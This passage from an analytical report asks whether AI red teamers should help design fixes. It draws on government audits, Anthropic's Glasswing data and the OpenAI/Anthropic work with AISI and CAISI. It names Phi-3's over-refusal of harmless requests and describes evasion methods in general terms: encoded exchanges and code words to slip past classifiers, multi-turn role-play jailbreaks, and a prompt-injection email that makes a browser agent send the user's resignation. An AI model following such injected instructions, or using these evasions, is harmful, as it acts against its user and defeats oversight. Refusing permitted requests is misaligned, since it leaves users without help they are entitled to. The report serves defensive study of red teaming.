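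However, being good at breaking a system doesn't guarantee being good at designing one. The tester may recommend five layers without knowing that two of them would make the chatbot too slow to use. Sinha and colleagues present their advice on layers and secure design as a change in what red teams report, so it more directly supports having testers recommend fixes than having them build fixes.

### Objections to helping

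Testers who help with a fix lose some of their independence. Having someone else run the follow-up test avoids self-review, but knowing the defences can also make testers less inventive. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws suggested by that training, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible. The pharmacy could have the tester finish her attacks and write her report before she discusses any fix. That would protect the current round of testing, but she would know the defences well by the next round, and the pharmacy might need a new tester.

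Separation doesn't guarantee an inventive search either. Another person Ren and colleagues interviewed, an outside expert, had a manager who told testers to use their imaginations and avoid strategies already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. The testers would therefore not have found out if any of those strategies still worked.

A jointly designed fix can also leave nobody clearly accountable when it fails. The pharmacy's developers might say the tester approved the filter, while the tester might say the developers later made it less strict to reduce complaints. To prevent this, the pharmacy can name one manager to make the decision and record what the tester recommended, what the developers adopted and what risk the manager accepted. A similar dispute can arise when the tester only reports risks, if the developers say the report was too vague to act on.

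Written records help less when the two sides have unequal power. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. In a joint design session, the engineers would probably get their way and could later point out that the red team had agreed. Red teamers in that position may be safer giving written advice, which the engineers can reject but can't present as consent.

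Testers may also go easy on colleagues. A worker at a red-teaming contractor told Ren and colleagues that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss had hinted that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team found serious flaws in weather-prediction software. Managers at first thought some of the fabricated disaster reports might do well on social media, but later ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the system's underlying design.

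Both of these testers worked for outside firms, and both exercises had separate red and blue teams. Keeping the testers away from the fix did not protect them from pressure by managers. Working with the developers every day could still add social pressure, since it is awkward to embarrass close colleagues. Ren and colleagues did not compare how lenient separate and merged teams were, so the interviews can't settle how much this matters. But they suggest that the pharmacy's tester should report to somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on launching the chatbot.

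### Recommending, co-designing and owning a fix

The case for recommending fixes is the strongest, because it takes little effort and uses some of the tester's knowledge. A recommendation also leaves the decision where Sinha and colleagues put it. But the tester has to guess which questions the developers will have.

Co-design makes fuller use of a tester's knowledge because she can respond to each proposed fix as it comes up. Microsoft's *Explore attack simulation and penetration testing*, a page about Microsoft 365, describes a red team that works with the blue team after an attack to resolve the vulnerabilities, each of which is retested in the next simulated attack. This takes more of the testers' time than writing advice does, and it exposes them more to loss of independence and disputes over blame. Co-design is easiest to justify when the flaw is serious, the obvious fix would probably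 miss related attacks, and someone else can run the follow-up test.

Testers' knowledge is little reason to make them responsible for the fix, since they can share what they know without building or maintaining anything. Some organisations do combine the roles. Microsoft's *MORSE security team takes proactive approach to finding bugs* describes a group of more than 60 people, made up of red, blue and green teams, that finds and repairs flaws in the company's software. The green team fixes widespread problems, using what the other two have learned. Before Microsoft released an update to its version of TLS, a protocol that secures connections to websites, the group found and fixed a flaw that would have let attackers run their own code on users' machines.

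That was a flaw in conventional software, where someone who reads the code closely enough to find a mistake can often correct it. But someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards by conversing with it may not know how to retrain the model or build a classifier. MORSE as a whole is responsible for its fixes, but it divides the work among three teams. Ren and colleagues attribute the merged roles they found partly to limited resources and pressure for efficiency. Those are understandable reasons for a small company to have the same engineers attack and repair a system, but they aren't evidence that the repairs are better.

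## Whether problems get fixed when testers only report them

A red team that only reports depends on other people to act on its findings. That works if they usually do, but if they often don't, something has to change, though not necessarily the testers' job. The most careful checks of whether reported problems get fixed come from the US government, where auditors have followed up on reports by separate teams that test weapons and airport security.

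### What government auditors counted

In October 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a review of security tests that the Defense Department ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons it was developing. In one case, the weapons programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to implement it. In another case, testers exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

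GAO gave these as examples and didn't give a rate for all weapons programmes, so 1 in 20 isn't an average. It also accepted that there can be good reasons to delay a repair. Officials from one programme were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. An update that would only inconvenience email users could be catastrophic in a missile. Some deployed weapons can only receive updates when they return to particular locations. Other officials doubted the test results because the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that an enemy would have more time and money than the testers.

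Employees of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) try to get guns and simulated bombs past their colleagues at airports. In 2015 the agency set up a process for dealing with system-wide weaknesses. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that one of TSA's two testing offices had since submitted nine vulnerabilities, and that none had been formally resolved by September 2018. In some cases officials took up to seven months to choose an office to start work on the problem. GAO attributed this partly to the lack of time frames and milestones. When GAO (2019) testified to Congress in June 2019, TSA had still not closed any of the nine by mitigating it.

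The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, also ran covert tests. According to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), TSA agreed with all eight of the resulting recommendations but had completed only one.

TSA then rewrote its rules. Since June 2019, an executive committee has had 60 days to name an owner and set a plan of action for each vulnerability. A revision in September added a senior sponsor and a quarterly review for each one, and missed milestones now go to the agency's top leadership. GAO eventually closed all nine of its own recommendations as implemented because TSA had adopted better procedures, but that doesn't prove TSA has fixed the nine vulnerabilities.

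The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General published a follow-up audit in 2020 on whether the department had acted on its cyber red teams' findings. It recommended that the commander of US Southern Command rank the risk of every unmitigated vulnerability in the red teams' reports, act immediately on the serious ones, and approve a plan with milestones for any that had to wait. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed this recommendation as open. Southern Command may have fixed many of the vulnerabilities by then, since a recommendation can stay open until every part of it is done.

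The other three open recommendations concern the red teams themselves. The inspector general wanted the department to work out how many teams and staff it needed, and what training and tools they should have. More than six years later, the department had not satisfied the inspector general on any of these, which gives some support to the argument that capable attackers are scarce.

No broader count for weapons seems to exist. DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) was meant to check whether weapons programmes had fixed the vulnerabilities testers found, but the office appears to have terminated the audit.

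These cases show that an organisation can pay for skilled testing and then leave the findings unaddressed for years, but not how often this happens, because auditors tend to look where they expect trouble. The auditors also didn't compare these programmes with similar ones in which the testers had helped fix the problems.

### Known flaws in AI models

Evidence about AI is thinner. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes how the non-profit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. FAR.AI asked it for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. But a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on the new one every time, and took an attacker about 15 minutes. Two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the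 time but took about 45 and 150 minutes.

DeepSeek could have caught the old jailbreak by rerunning it on the new model before release, while it could still repair every copy. The case shows that a publicly known flaw can survive into the next model. However, it provides little evidence of what developers do with reports, because Struppek and colleagues don't mention anyone reporting the jailbreak to DeepSeek.

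In another case, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak he had found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say he included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to know whether anyone had read the email.

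Without records of fixes, outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer quietly repaired a flaw or ignored it. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed published red-teaming exercises and found that organisers documented their fixes poorly. The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI is one exception.

### A backlog of software flaws found by AI

The most detailed public record of what happens to a large number of reports concerns conventional software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model to look for security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. It reports what it finds to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after each project, and they decide what to do. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals:

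| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic had reported. In May, they had patched 97 of 1,596 findings, or about 6%, according to the same dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). The share doubled in just over five months, but the number of reported findings without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The comparison is rough because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

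Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower figure from the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 others that maintainers knew about. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the number marked as fixed rises by only 15 between September and November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article in the German trade press, explains that Anthropic counts all 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch, and that 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The article also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

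On either count, maintainers have patched only a small fraction, but some of the rest don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 34 of them, finding that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirming six as low-severity flaws.

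For the real flaws, the main obstacle seems to be maintainers' limited time rather than the difficulty of the repair. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, a patch for a serious bug took about two weeks on average. That average can include only the bugs that maintainers had already fixed, which may have been the easier ones. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond. Anthropic also has confirmed bugs that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

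Companies that use the model on their own products can assign employees to fix what it finds. Anthropic wrote in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. These figures don't show what share of their findings the companies fixed, but a company with paid engineers and its own product at risk can act on a long list much more easily than a volunteer who gets the list from a stranger.

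Reporting without repairing can also work well for open-source projects. KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller AI-assisted search for flaws. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects and says 80% now have a fix. The publisher attributes this to checking each finding and attaching a reproducible demonstration before any maintainer sees it, which also limits how many it can send. The publisher is describing its own service, and the flaws it found may have been easier to fix than those Anthropic found. But if the 80% figure is right, maintainers will act on good reports from people who don't help with the repair, as long as they don't receive too many.

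### Why reported problems stay open

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot still gives out doses six months after a tester found the problem. The managers need to know why before they can decide whether to ask her to help fix it.

A tester's report may never reach anyone at the company. More than a third of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no channel for reports, though the share ranged from 8% among model providers to 68% among data science and machine-learning platforms. Companies that have a channel may still exclude some problems from it. Of the eleven disclosure policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid answering reports for fear of lawsuits, since a record that they knew of a danger could later help prove negligence. These obstacles mainly affect independent testers, because a red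 team employed or contracted by the company knows whom to tell.

A report can also reach one company that needs it and miss another. This happened with the training-data flaw that OpenAI fixed but Google's later models still had, and nobody had the job of passing the finding on.

Sometimes no one is responsible for acting on a report. TSA officials spent up to seven months deciding who should act. The pharmacy could lose as much time if its managers think the AI developer should retrain the model while the developer thinks the pharmacy should add a filter. Responsibility can also lapse after someone has chosen a fix, as in the weapons programme where a contractor was supposed to carry it out.

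A lack of deadlines causes similar delays. TSA had none for the main steps of its process. Among disclosure policies, 65% of those that mention AI vulnerabilities give a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of those that don't mention them. A timeline for responding is a weaker promise than a deadline for fixing, and even a deadline for fixing may achieve little by itself. The Department of Veterans Affairs requires its staff to fix high-risk vulnerabilities within 60 days, but GAO found that, as of July 2025, the department had left two of them open for 17 to 21 months. For one system, the planned repair date for a high-risk flaw had passed 15 months earlier, and staff hadn't updated it.

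Other problems have no complete fix. Google told bug hunters that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI excluded some model problems because developers can't fix them directly. But developers can still make jailbreaks far more expensive. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The spread in costs suggests that some developers could do much more with methods that others already have.

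Finally, managers may have decided to live with the risk. In their disclosure policies, GitHub accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability, and the travel company Skyscanner regards some odd behaviour as acceptable in a language model. Such decisions can be sensible. The pharmacy might reasonably let its chatbot repeat the dose printed on a packet of aspirin, though a strict tester would count that as a failure. But managers need to record who accepted the risk, why, and when to look at it again, so that an auditor who finds an old, unfixed problem can tell whether it was accepted or neglected, and can question the reasoning.

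### Involving the tester or giving the report more force

A tester's knowledge is most useful when the developers don't know how to fix the problem or would otherwise fix too little of it. It would have made little difference in the best-documented government cases, because the weapons programme already had a solution and TSA first needed an office to take charge. In both cases a tester could still have helped by coming back after a month to ask what had happened. That takes persistence rather than design skill, so a clerk with a list of open findings could also do it.

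If the developers are short of time, the finder could send a finished repair along with the report. When an AI model finds the flaw, the same model could write the patch with little extra work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested how well models from OpenAI and Anthropic write such patches. They chose six serious and complicated flaws in real software and varied the instructions and information they gave the models. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change anything else. Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause.

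Both developers have since released stronger models, and six difficult flaws may not represent the average bug. But someone who knows the software still has to review a patch from outside. If half the patches a maintainer receives are wrong, checking them may take her as long as writing her own. A few AI companies ask human bug hunters to suggest a remedy with each report. This burdens the maintainer less, because ignoring a bad suggestion is easier than finding the mistake in a plausible patch.

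The alternative is to make reports harder to ignore, as TSA did in 2019. Under similar rules, the pharmacy would name an owner for the dosing problem within a set number of days and agree on a date for the repair. A senior manager would review progress every quarter, and the chief executive would hear about any missed date. The tester would stay independent because she wouldn't have to work on the fix. But this works only if the chief executive cares, and the experience at Veterans Affairs suggests an organisation can miss its own deadlines for a long time with few consequences.

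A release gate gives the report more force. The pharmacy could refuse to launch a new version of the chatbot until the developers have fixed every serious finding or a named executive has accepted the risk in writing. A developer that replayed known jailbreaks at such a gate would catch a failure like DeepSeek's. Some existing rules also require a retest.

Gates also have drawbacks. They give developers a reason to argue that a finding isn't serious, and put pressure on testers to agree when the launch date is close. They also require enough testers. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's warning that new weapons may reach troops faster than the Pentagon's independent test office can examine them. When testers can't keep up, an organisation may be tempted to let products through untested.

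Outsiders can't set a company's deadlines or block its launch, but they can publish their findings. In conventional security, researchers traditionally gave a company a few months to fix a flaw before making it public, and the approaching date encouraged the company to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that confidentiality agreements have removed this pressure for the most dangerous jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, but their confidentiality agreements cover all findings. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Anthropic also runs a programme for jailbreaks that get one of its models to help with cyberattacks, and anybody can use it without signing such an agreement.

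Publishing a working jailbreak could do great harm if the developer hasn't fixed it, or can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness. Developers would publish their criteria for rating severity and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

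In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive jailbreak reports year-round, rate them on a common scale and notify every affected developer at once. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models. In the training-data case, Google would have heard about the flaw at the same time as OpenAI. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for conventional software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process, but the tool can succeed only if developers take part.

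The clearinghouse would have no power to order a repair. It would rely on publicity, which works better on companies that worry about their reputations. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he has an interest in developers taking such reports seriously. But his proposal would produce figures on how many reported jailbreaks each developer fixes and how quickly, which neither side of the debate has now.

A tester who can't publish details can still prove what she reported and when. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Any change to the document produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding before it tells the maintainers, adds the severity after it sends the report, and adds the details once the time allowed for a repair is over. Anyone can then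 recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the finding. If a red teamer did the same with a jailbreak, the developer could no longer claim that it had never heard of the problem or that the original report was about something else.

Pressure to close findings can backfire if closing them is all that counts. Suppose the pharmacy's managers promise to close every serious finding within 30 days and publish their record. On day 29, a developer who hasn't found a good solution could block only the exact wording of the tester's requests and mark the finding as fixed. The pharmacy would meet its deadline, but its chatbot would still give out doses when requests were worded differently.

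## What happened when testers and developers worked on fixes together

If the pharmacy's tester works alongside the developers, she can object when they propose blocking only the exact wording of her requests. But she may also become too familiar with the defences and their developers to test the defences properly. The fullest public accounts of such cooperation date from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic worked with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

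### Repeated testing at OpenAI

In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI uses to keep people from making biological weapons with its models. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff on particular problems. OpenAI built special test set-ups based on what AISI had already found.

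AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI itself changed its product, policy enforcement and classifiers. For example, its engineers changed product settings that had let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring system and to measure the improvement. If it used the same jailbreaks from that set for both, the score probably overstates how well the system handles new ones.

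OpenAI reports four rounds of testing and patching in its system card for ChatGPT Agent, a document about the product's risks and testing. AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with AISI for further testing. The claim that the patches worked therefore still rested on OpenAI's own judgment when it published the card.

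AISI kept finding weaknesses the following month. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports that AISI got past the model's trained refusals in several ways without making its answers worse. The monitoring system caught most of these attacks, but one got past every layer of defence, and OpenAI was still working on a patch when it published the card.

AISI nevertheless thought the safeguards had become much stronger, according to OpenAI. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many warnings while developing one. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testers.

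### A fix within one business day

CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

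That is far quicker than the government cases, in which some findings stayed open for years. However, OpenAI describes a report followed by a repair, and a team that only reports risks could have achieved the same result. The two original flaws were in conventional software, where a small change is often enough to fix a problem. The attack also needed every link in the chain to work, so OpenAI could have stopped it by breaking any one. OpenAI has not said which link it broke, or whether CAISI attacked the product again after the fix.

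Cooperation may have mattered more before the report than after it. CAISI already knew the system's design and kept working until it could show what the two flaws did in combination. A tester who wasn't working with OpenAI might have reported them separately, and OpenAI could reasonably have rated both as minor.

### A redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic gave two government bodies, US CAISI and UK AISI, several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that detect and block jailbreaks. The two bodies tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily communication during critical phases and frequent technical discussions.

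The testers got past early classifiers by inserting false statements about the conversation, and Anthropic patched this. They also disguised requests with ciphers, and Anthropic improved its detection of disguised text. Finally, they developed a universal jailbreak that encoded whole exchanges in a way the classifiers missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks rather than block only that encoding. As at OpenAI, the company's own technical staff made the changes.

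Anthropic doesn't describe the new structure, but it published research on a similar change a few months later. In the older design, one classifier read the user's message and another read the model's reply, each without access to the other half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways to get around this. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model reply in code words that only someone who had seen the request would understand. The researchers replaced the user-message classifier with one that also reads the reply as the model writes it, using the request as context.

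The pharmacy's chatbot shows why this helps. Suppose a customer asks it to call tablets "stamps" and then asks how many stamps to use. A filter that checks only the reply would allow "use two stamps every six hours", while one that checks the whole exchange can detect that this is a dose. Blocking the word "stamps" would stop this customer, but not one who chose another word, such as "buttons".

Cunningham and colleagues had another reason to address the whole class of attacks. Disguising a conversation usually makes the model less capable, which limits what an attacker gains. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without any disguise, 32% under one attack, and 49% under another. The researchers concluded that attackers could probably find other versions that reduced the model's capability even less.

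The first version of the new design needed about 50% more computing than the old one, though the researchers later sharply reduced the amount. In Anthropic's own tests, red teamers found serious weaknesses in it at less than half the previous rate. But Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, attribute the discovery of the old design's weaknesses to their own additional testing, and don't say that this was the redesign the government testers prompted. If the company would have found the same problem by itself, the collaboration may only have made the redesign happen sooner.

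### Cooperation and access

The testers got much more than regular meetings. Both companies also let them see and use things that an ordinary attacker could not:

| | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased defences | Prototype safeguards | Early versions of the classifiers |
| Weakened versions | Models without certain guardrails; selected defences and account bans switched off | A range of models, from unprotected to fully protected |
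| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse; details of the safeguards' design | Design of the safeguards; known vulnerabilities; content rules, with specific forbidden requests and grading criteria |
| Feedback during an attack | The monitoring models' reasoning | The classifiers' scores |

This access could explain much of the success. A tester who sees a classifier's score after each attempt knows whether she is getting closer, whereas an outsider learns only that the attempt failed. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for an attacker without such access to find. The companies provided access and cooperation together, so nobody can tell from these cases how much each contributed.

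OpenAI's other testers offer a rough comparison. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had 16 red teamers with relevant doctorates attack a preliminary version through the normal web interface. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before release it either patched each of those 16 submissions or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. These testers had less access, and OpenAI mentions no weekly meetings with them, but it still acted on their findings.

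The difference is clearer in what the testers found. On ChatGPT Agent, FAR.AI spent 40 hours and found three attacks that each overcame some of the defences, while AISI found seven universal attacks. On GPT-5, FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found no attack that got past every layer and still produced high-quality answers, while AISI found one that got past every layer. But AISI had months to work and far more information, and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours AISI's testers spent. The comparison suggests that a team with AISI's advantages finds more serious problems, but it doesn't show that the resulting fixes were better.

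The evidence also comes from organisations with an interest in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025. The AI Security Institute's statement and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are brief and refer readers to the companies for details. AISI's job includes helping developers, so it has reason to want the work to look successful. Both government bodies depend on companies to give them access. Even so, OpenAI's admission that it released GPT-5 with one jailbreak unpatched makes its account more credible, because a company that only wanted publicity could have left that out.

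A developer could test directly whether cooperation improves fixes. Suppose a red team finds twelve weaknesses in a system. The developer picks six at random and discusses the fixes with the testers, and repairs the other six from written reports alone. A different team, which doesn't know which fixes were discussed, then attacks all twelve. The first team had the same access to the system for both sets of weaknesses, so access could not explain a difference in how well the fixes hold up.

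Twelve findings would probably be too few, however. Even if discussion made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as five of the six discussed fixes holding against three of the other six, or larger, about 27% of the time. Several developers would have to pool their results. The news site MeriTalk reports that CAISI now also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes pooling more feasible.

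### Microsoft's break-fix rounds

Microsoft had already tried repeated rounds of testing and fixing on Phi-3, its 2024 family of small language models. The company's report, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), calls this a "break-fix" cycle. The developers trained the model on examples of safe behaviour and used standard tests to choose a version worth attacking. They passed it to Microsoft's AI red team, which worked independently. The red team reported the problems it found, the developers wrote new training examples to address them, and the cycle began again.

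The two sides therefore cooperated without designing fixes together, which fits the red team's role of only reporting risks. The red team also chose its categories of harm from a company-wide standard, and these did not always match the categories in the developers' training examples. This made the testers less likely to test only for harms the developers had already worked on.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average than before. Microsoft measured this on prompts that the red team had used, and it doesn't say whether the developers had kept those prompts, or close variants, out of the training examples. The reduction on unfamiliar attacks could therefore be smaller. Microsoft says that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round typically can, but it didn't publish results from a single long round of training for comparison.

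The finished models also refused many harmless requests. On a public test of over-refusal, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%. A version of Meta's Llama 3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, refusing 81.5% and 2.4%. Microsoft reports these figures only for the finished models, so they don't show whether the break-fix rounds caused the over-refusal. But testers need to check for it, because a red team that looks only for harmful answers might approve a pharmacy chatbot that refuses a quarter of its customers' ordinary questions.

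A later version, Phi-3.5, still had a weakness after these rounds. When the red team tested it in four languages, it usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common jailbreaks, but a role-playing strategy spread over several messages produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language. For the next model, Phi-4, the red team held a two-week exercise and found several risky behaviours. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the developers addressed them with further safety training.

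Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, but their account of over 80 operations doesn't show how much the cycles help. They don't say how many of the red team's findings led to successful fixes. Of their five case studies, only the one on the video-processing service describes a repair. Comparing products that went through several rounds with products that went through one would be more informative, and Microsoft may have the records to do it.

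### An automated loop for the Atlas browser

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had automated much of this cycle for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which an agent can read pages, click and type for the user. The danger is prompt injection, in which the agent follows malicious instructions in the content it reads. In one of the company's demonstrations, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a malicious email in the inbox and follows its instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

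OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. Before settling on an attack, the model can try it in a simulator that returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It uses this record to revise the attack, often several times. The company's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's reasoning.

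OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks it currently fails to resist. Staff also study the records for weaknesses outside the model, such as in the monitoring system or the agent's standing instructions. By December, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a new agent trained through this process. The attacker had found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human red teaming nor outside reports.

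An automated attacker avoids some of the problems of human cooperation. Fear of embarrassing a colleague doesn't hold it back, and it can start attacking the repaired agent at once. It also avoids the loss of knowledge between tester and developer, because the developers have a record of every attempt, including the failures. But it may still search too narrowly, as He and colleagues suspected of the programs they studied. OpenAI says its attacker found new kinds of attack, but doesn't say how many, or how often they succeeded against the old and new agents.

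Human testers or a separately trained attacker would check the repaired agent better than the attacker that helped train it. OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

OpenAI has since extended continuous testing beyond the browser. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, it reports searching for universal jailbreaks using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 AI chip. It planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks that people reported.

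### Whether cooperation makes testers less effective

The best evidence that closeness to developers can make testers less effective comes from Ren and colleagues' 17 interviews. They recruited participants through social media and personal referrals, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. More than half had worked in red teaming for less than a year. The interviews can therefore show ways in which testers become less effective, but not how common these are.

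One of these ways begins before the test. Red teams often work from a list of risks to examine, and the defenders sometimes review it in advance. Ren and colleagues found that the defenders may then strengthen the system against everything on the list. That makes the system safer if the changes work, but the red team gets less from testing those risks, and its managers may encourage it to find something new. Suppose the pharmacy's developers see "doses in stories" on the tester's plan and quickly add a filter. If she then moves on to other attacks, nobody finds out whether the filter works. She could avoid this by not sharing her detailed plan until she has finished testing, or by testing the listed risks anyway.

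Testers who also help fix a product don't always become more lenient about its faults. The engineer whose team both attacks its company's app and works out how to fix it also described conflict with management. The app lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually, and its early test results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store. Her colleagues joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposing sides.

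A contractor's leaders stopped his team's attacks on weather-prediction software. He believed they did so because "they want the blue team to win." The leaders might have given another reason, such as fear of disrupting a working system, since his team had managed to pause the sensors connected to it. Either way, the red and blue teams there were separate, so the case is not evidence against cooperating on fixes.

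The sources also disagree about how much testers should know. Anthropic gave government testers its safeguard designs and a list of known vulnerabilities so that they could concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". The university researcher who warned Ren and colleagues about the "defense trap" thought that such knowledge makes attackers predictable. Both could be right, because testers who study the design may find more flaws in the parts they have read about and fewer in places that neither they nor the designers have considered. In part of its work with AISI and CAISI, OpenAI narrowed the search further by supplying the specific biological questions that the testers tried to get the models to answer. A developer with enough money could hire two teams and show the design to only one.

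AISI, at least, kept finding serious problems. After working with OpenAI for about three months, it got past all of GPT-5's defences, and in 2026 it developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Its testers work for a government, so OpenAI's managers don't decide their pay or promotion. An employee who helps her own colleagues with a fix has less protection from that kind of pressure, so AISI's record is weak evidence of how she would behave.

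It is also hard to tell when testers have become less effective. AISI found universal attacks harder to develop towards the end of its work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's safeguards may have improved, or the testers may have run out of ideas. A fresh team could help to distinguish the two by attacking the same version with the same access and the same amount of time. If the new team found much more, the developer would have reason to rotate its testers. FAR.AI's work on GPT-5 comes closest to such a check. FAR.AI found less than AISI did, but it had less access and probably less time.

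## How a follow-up test shows whether a fix works

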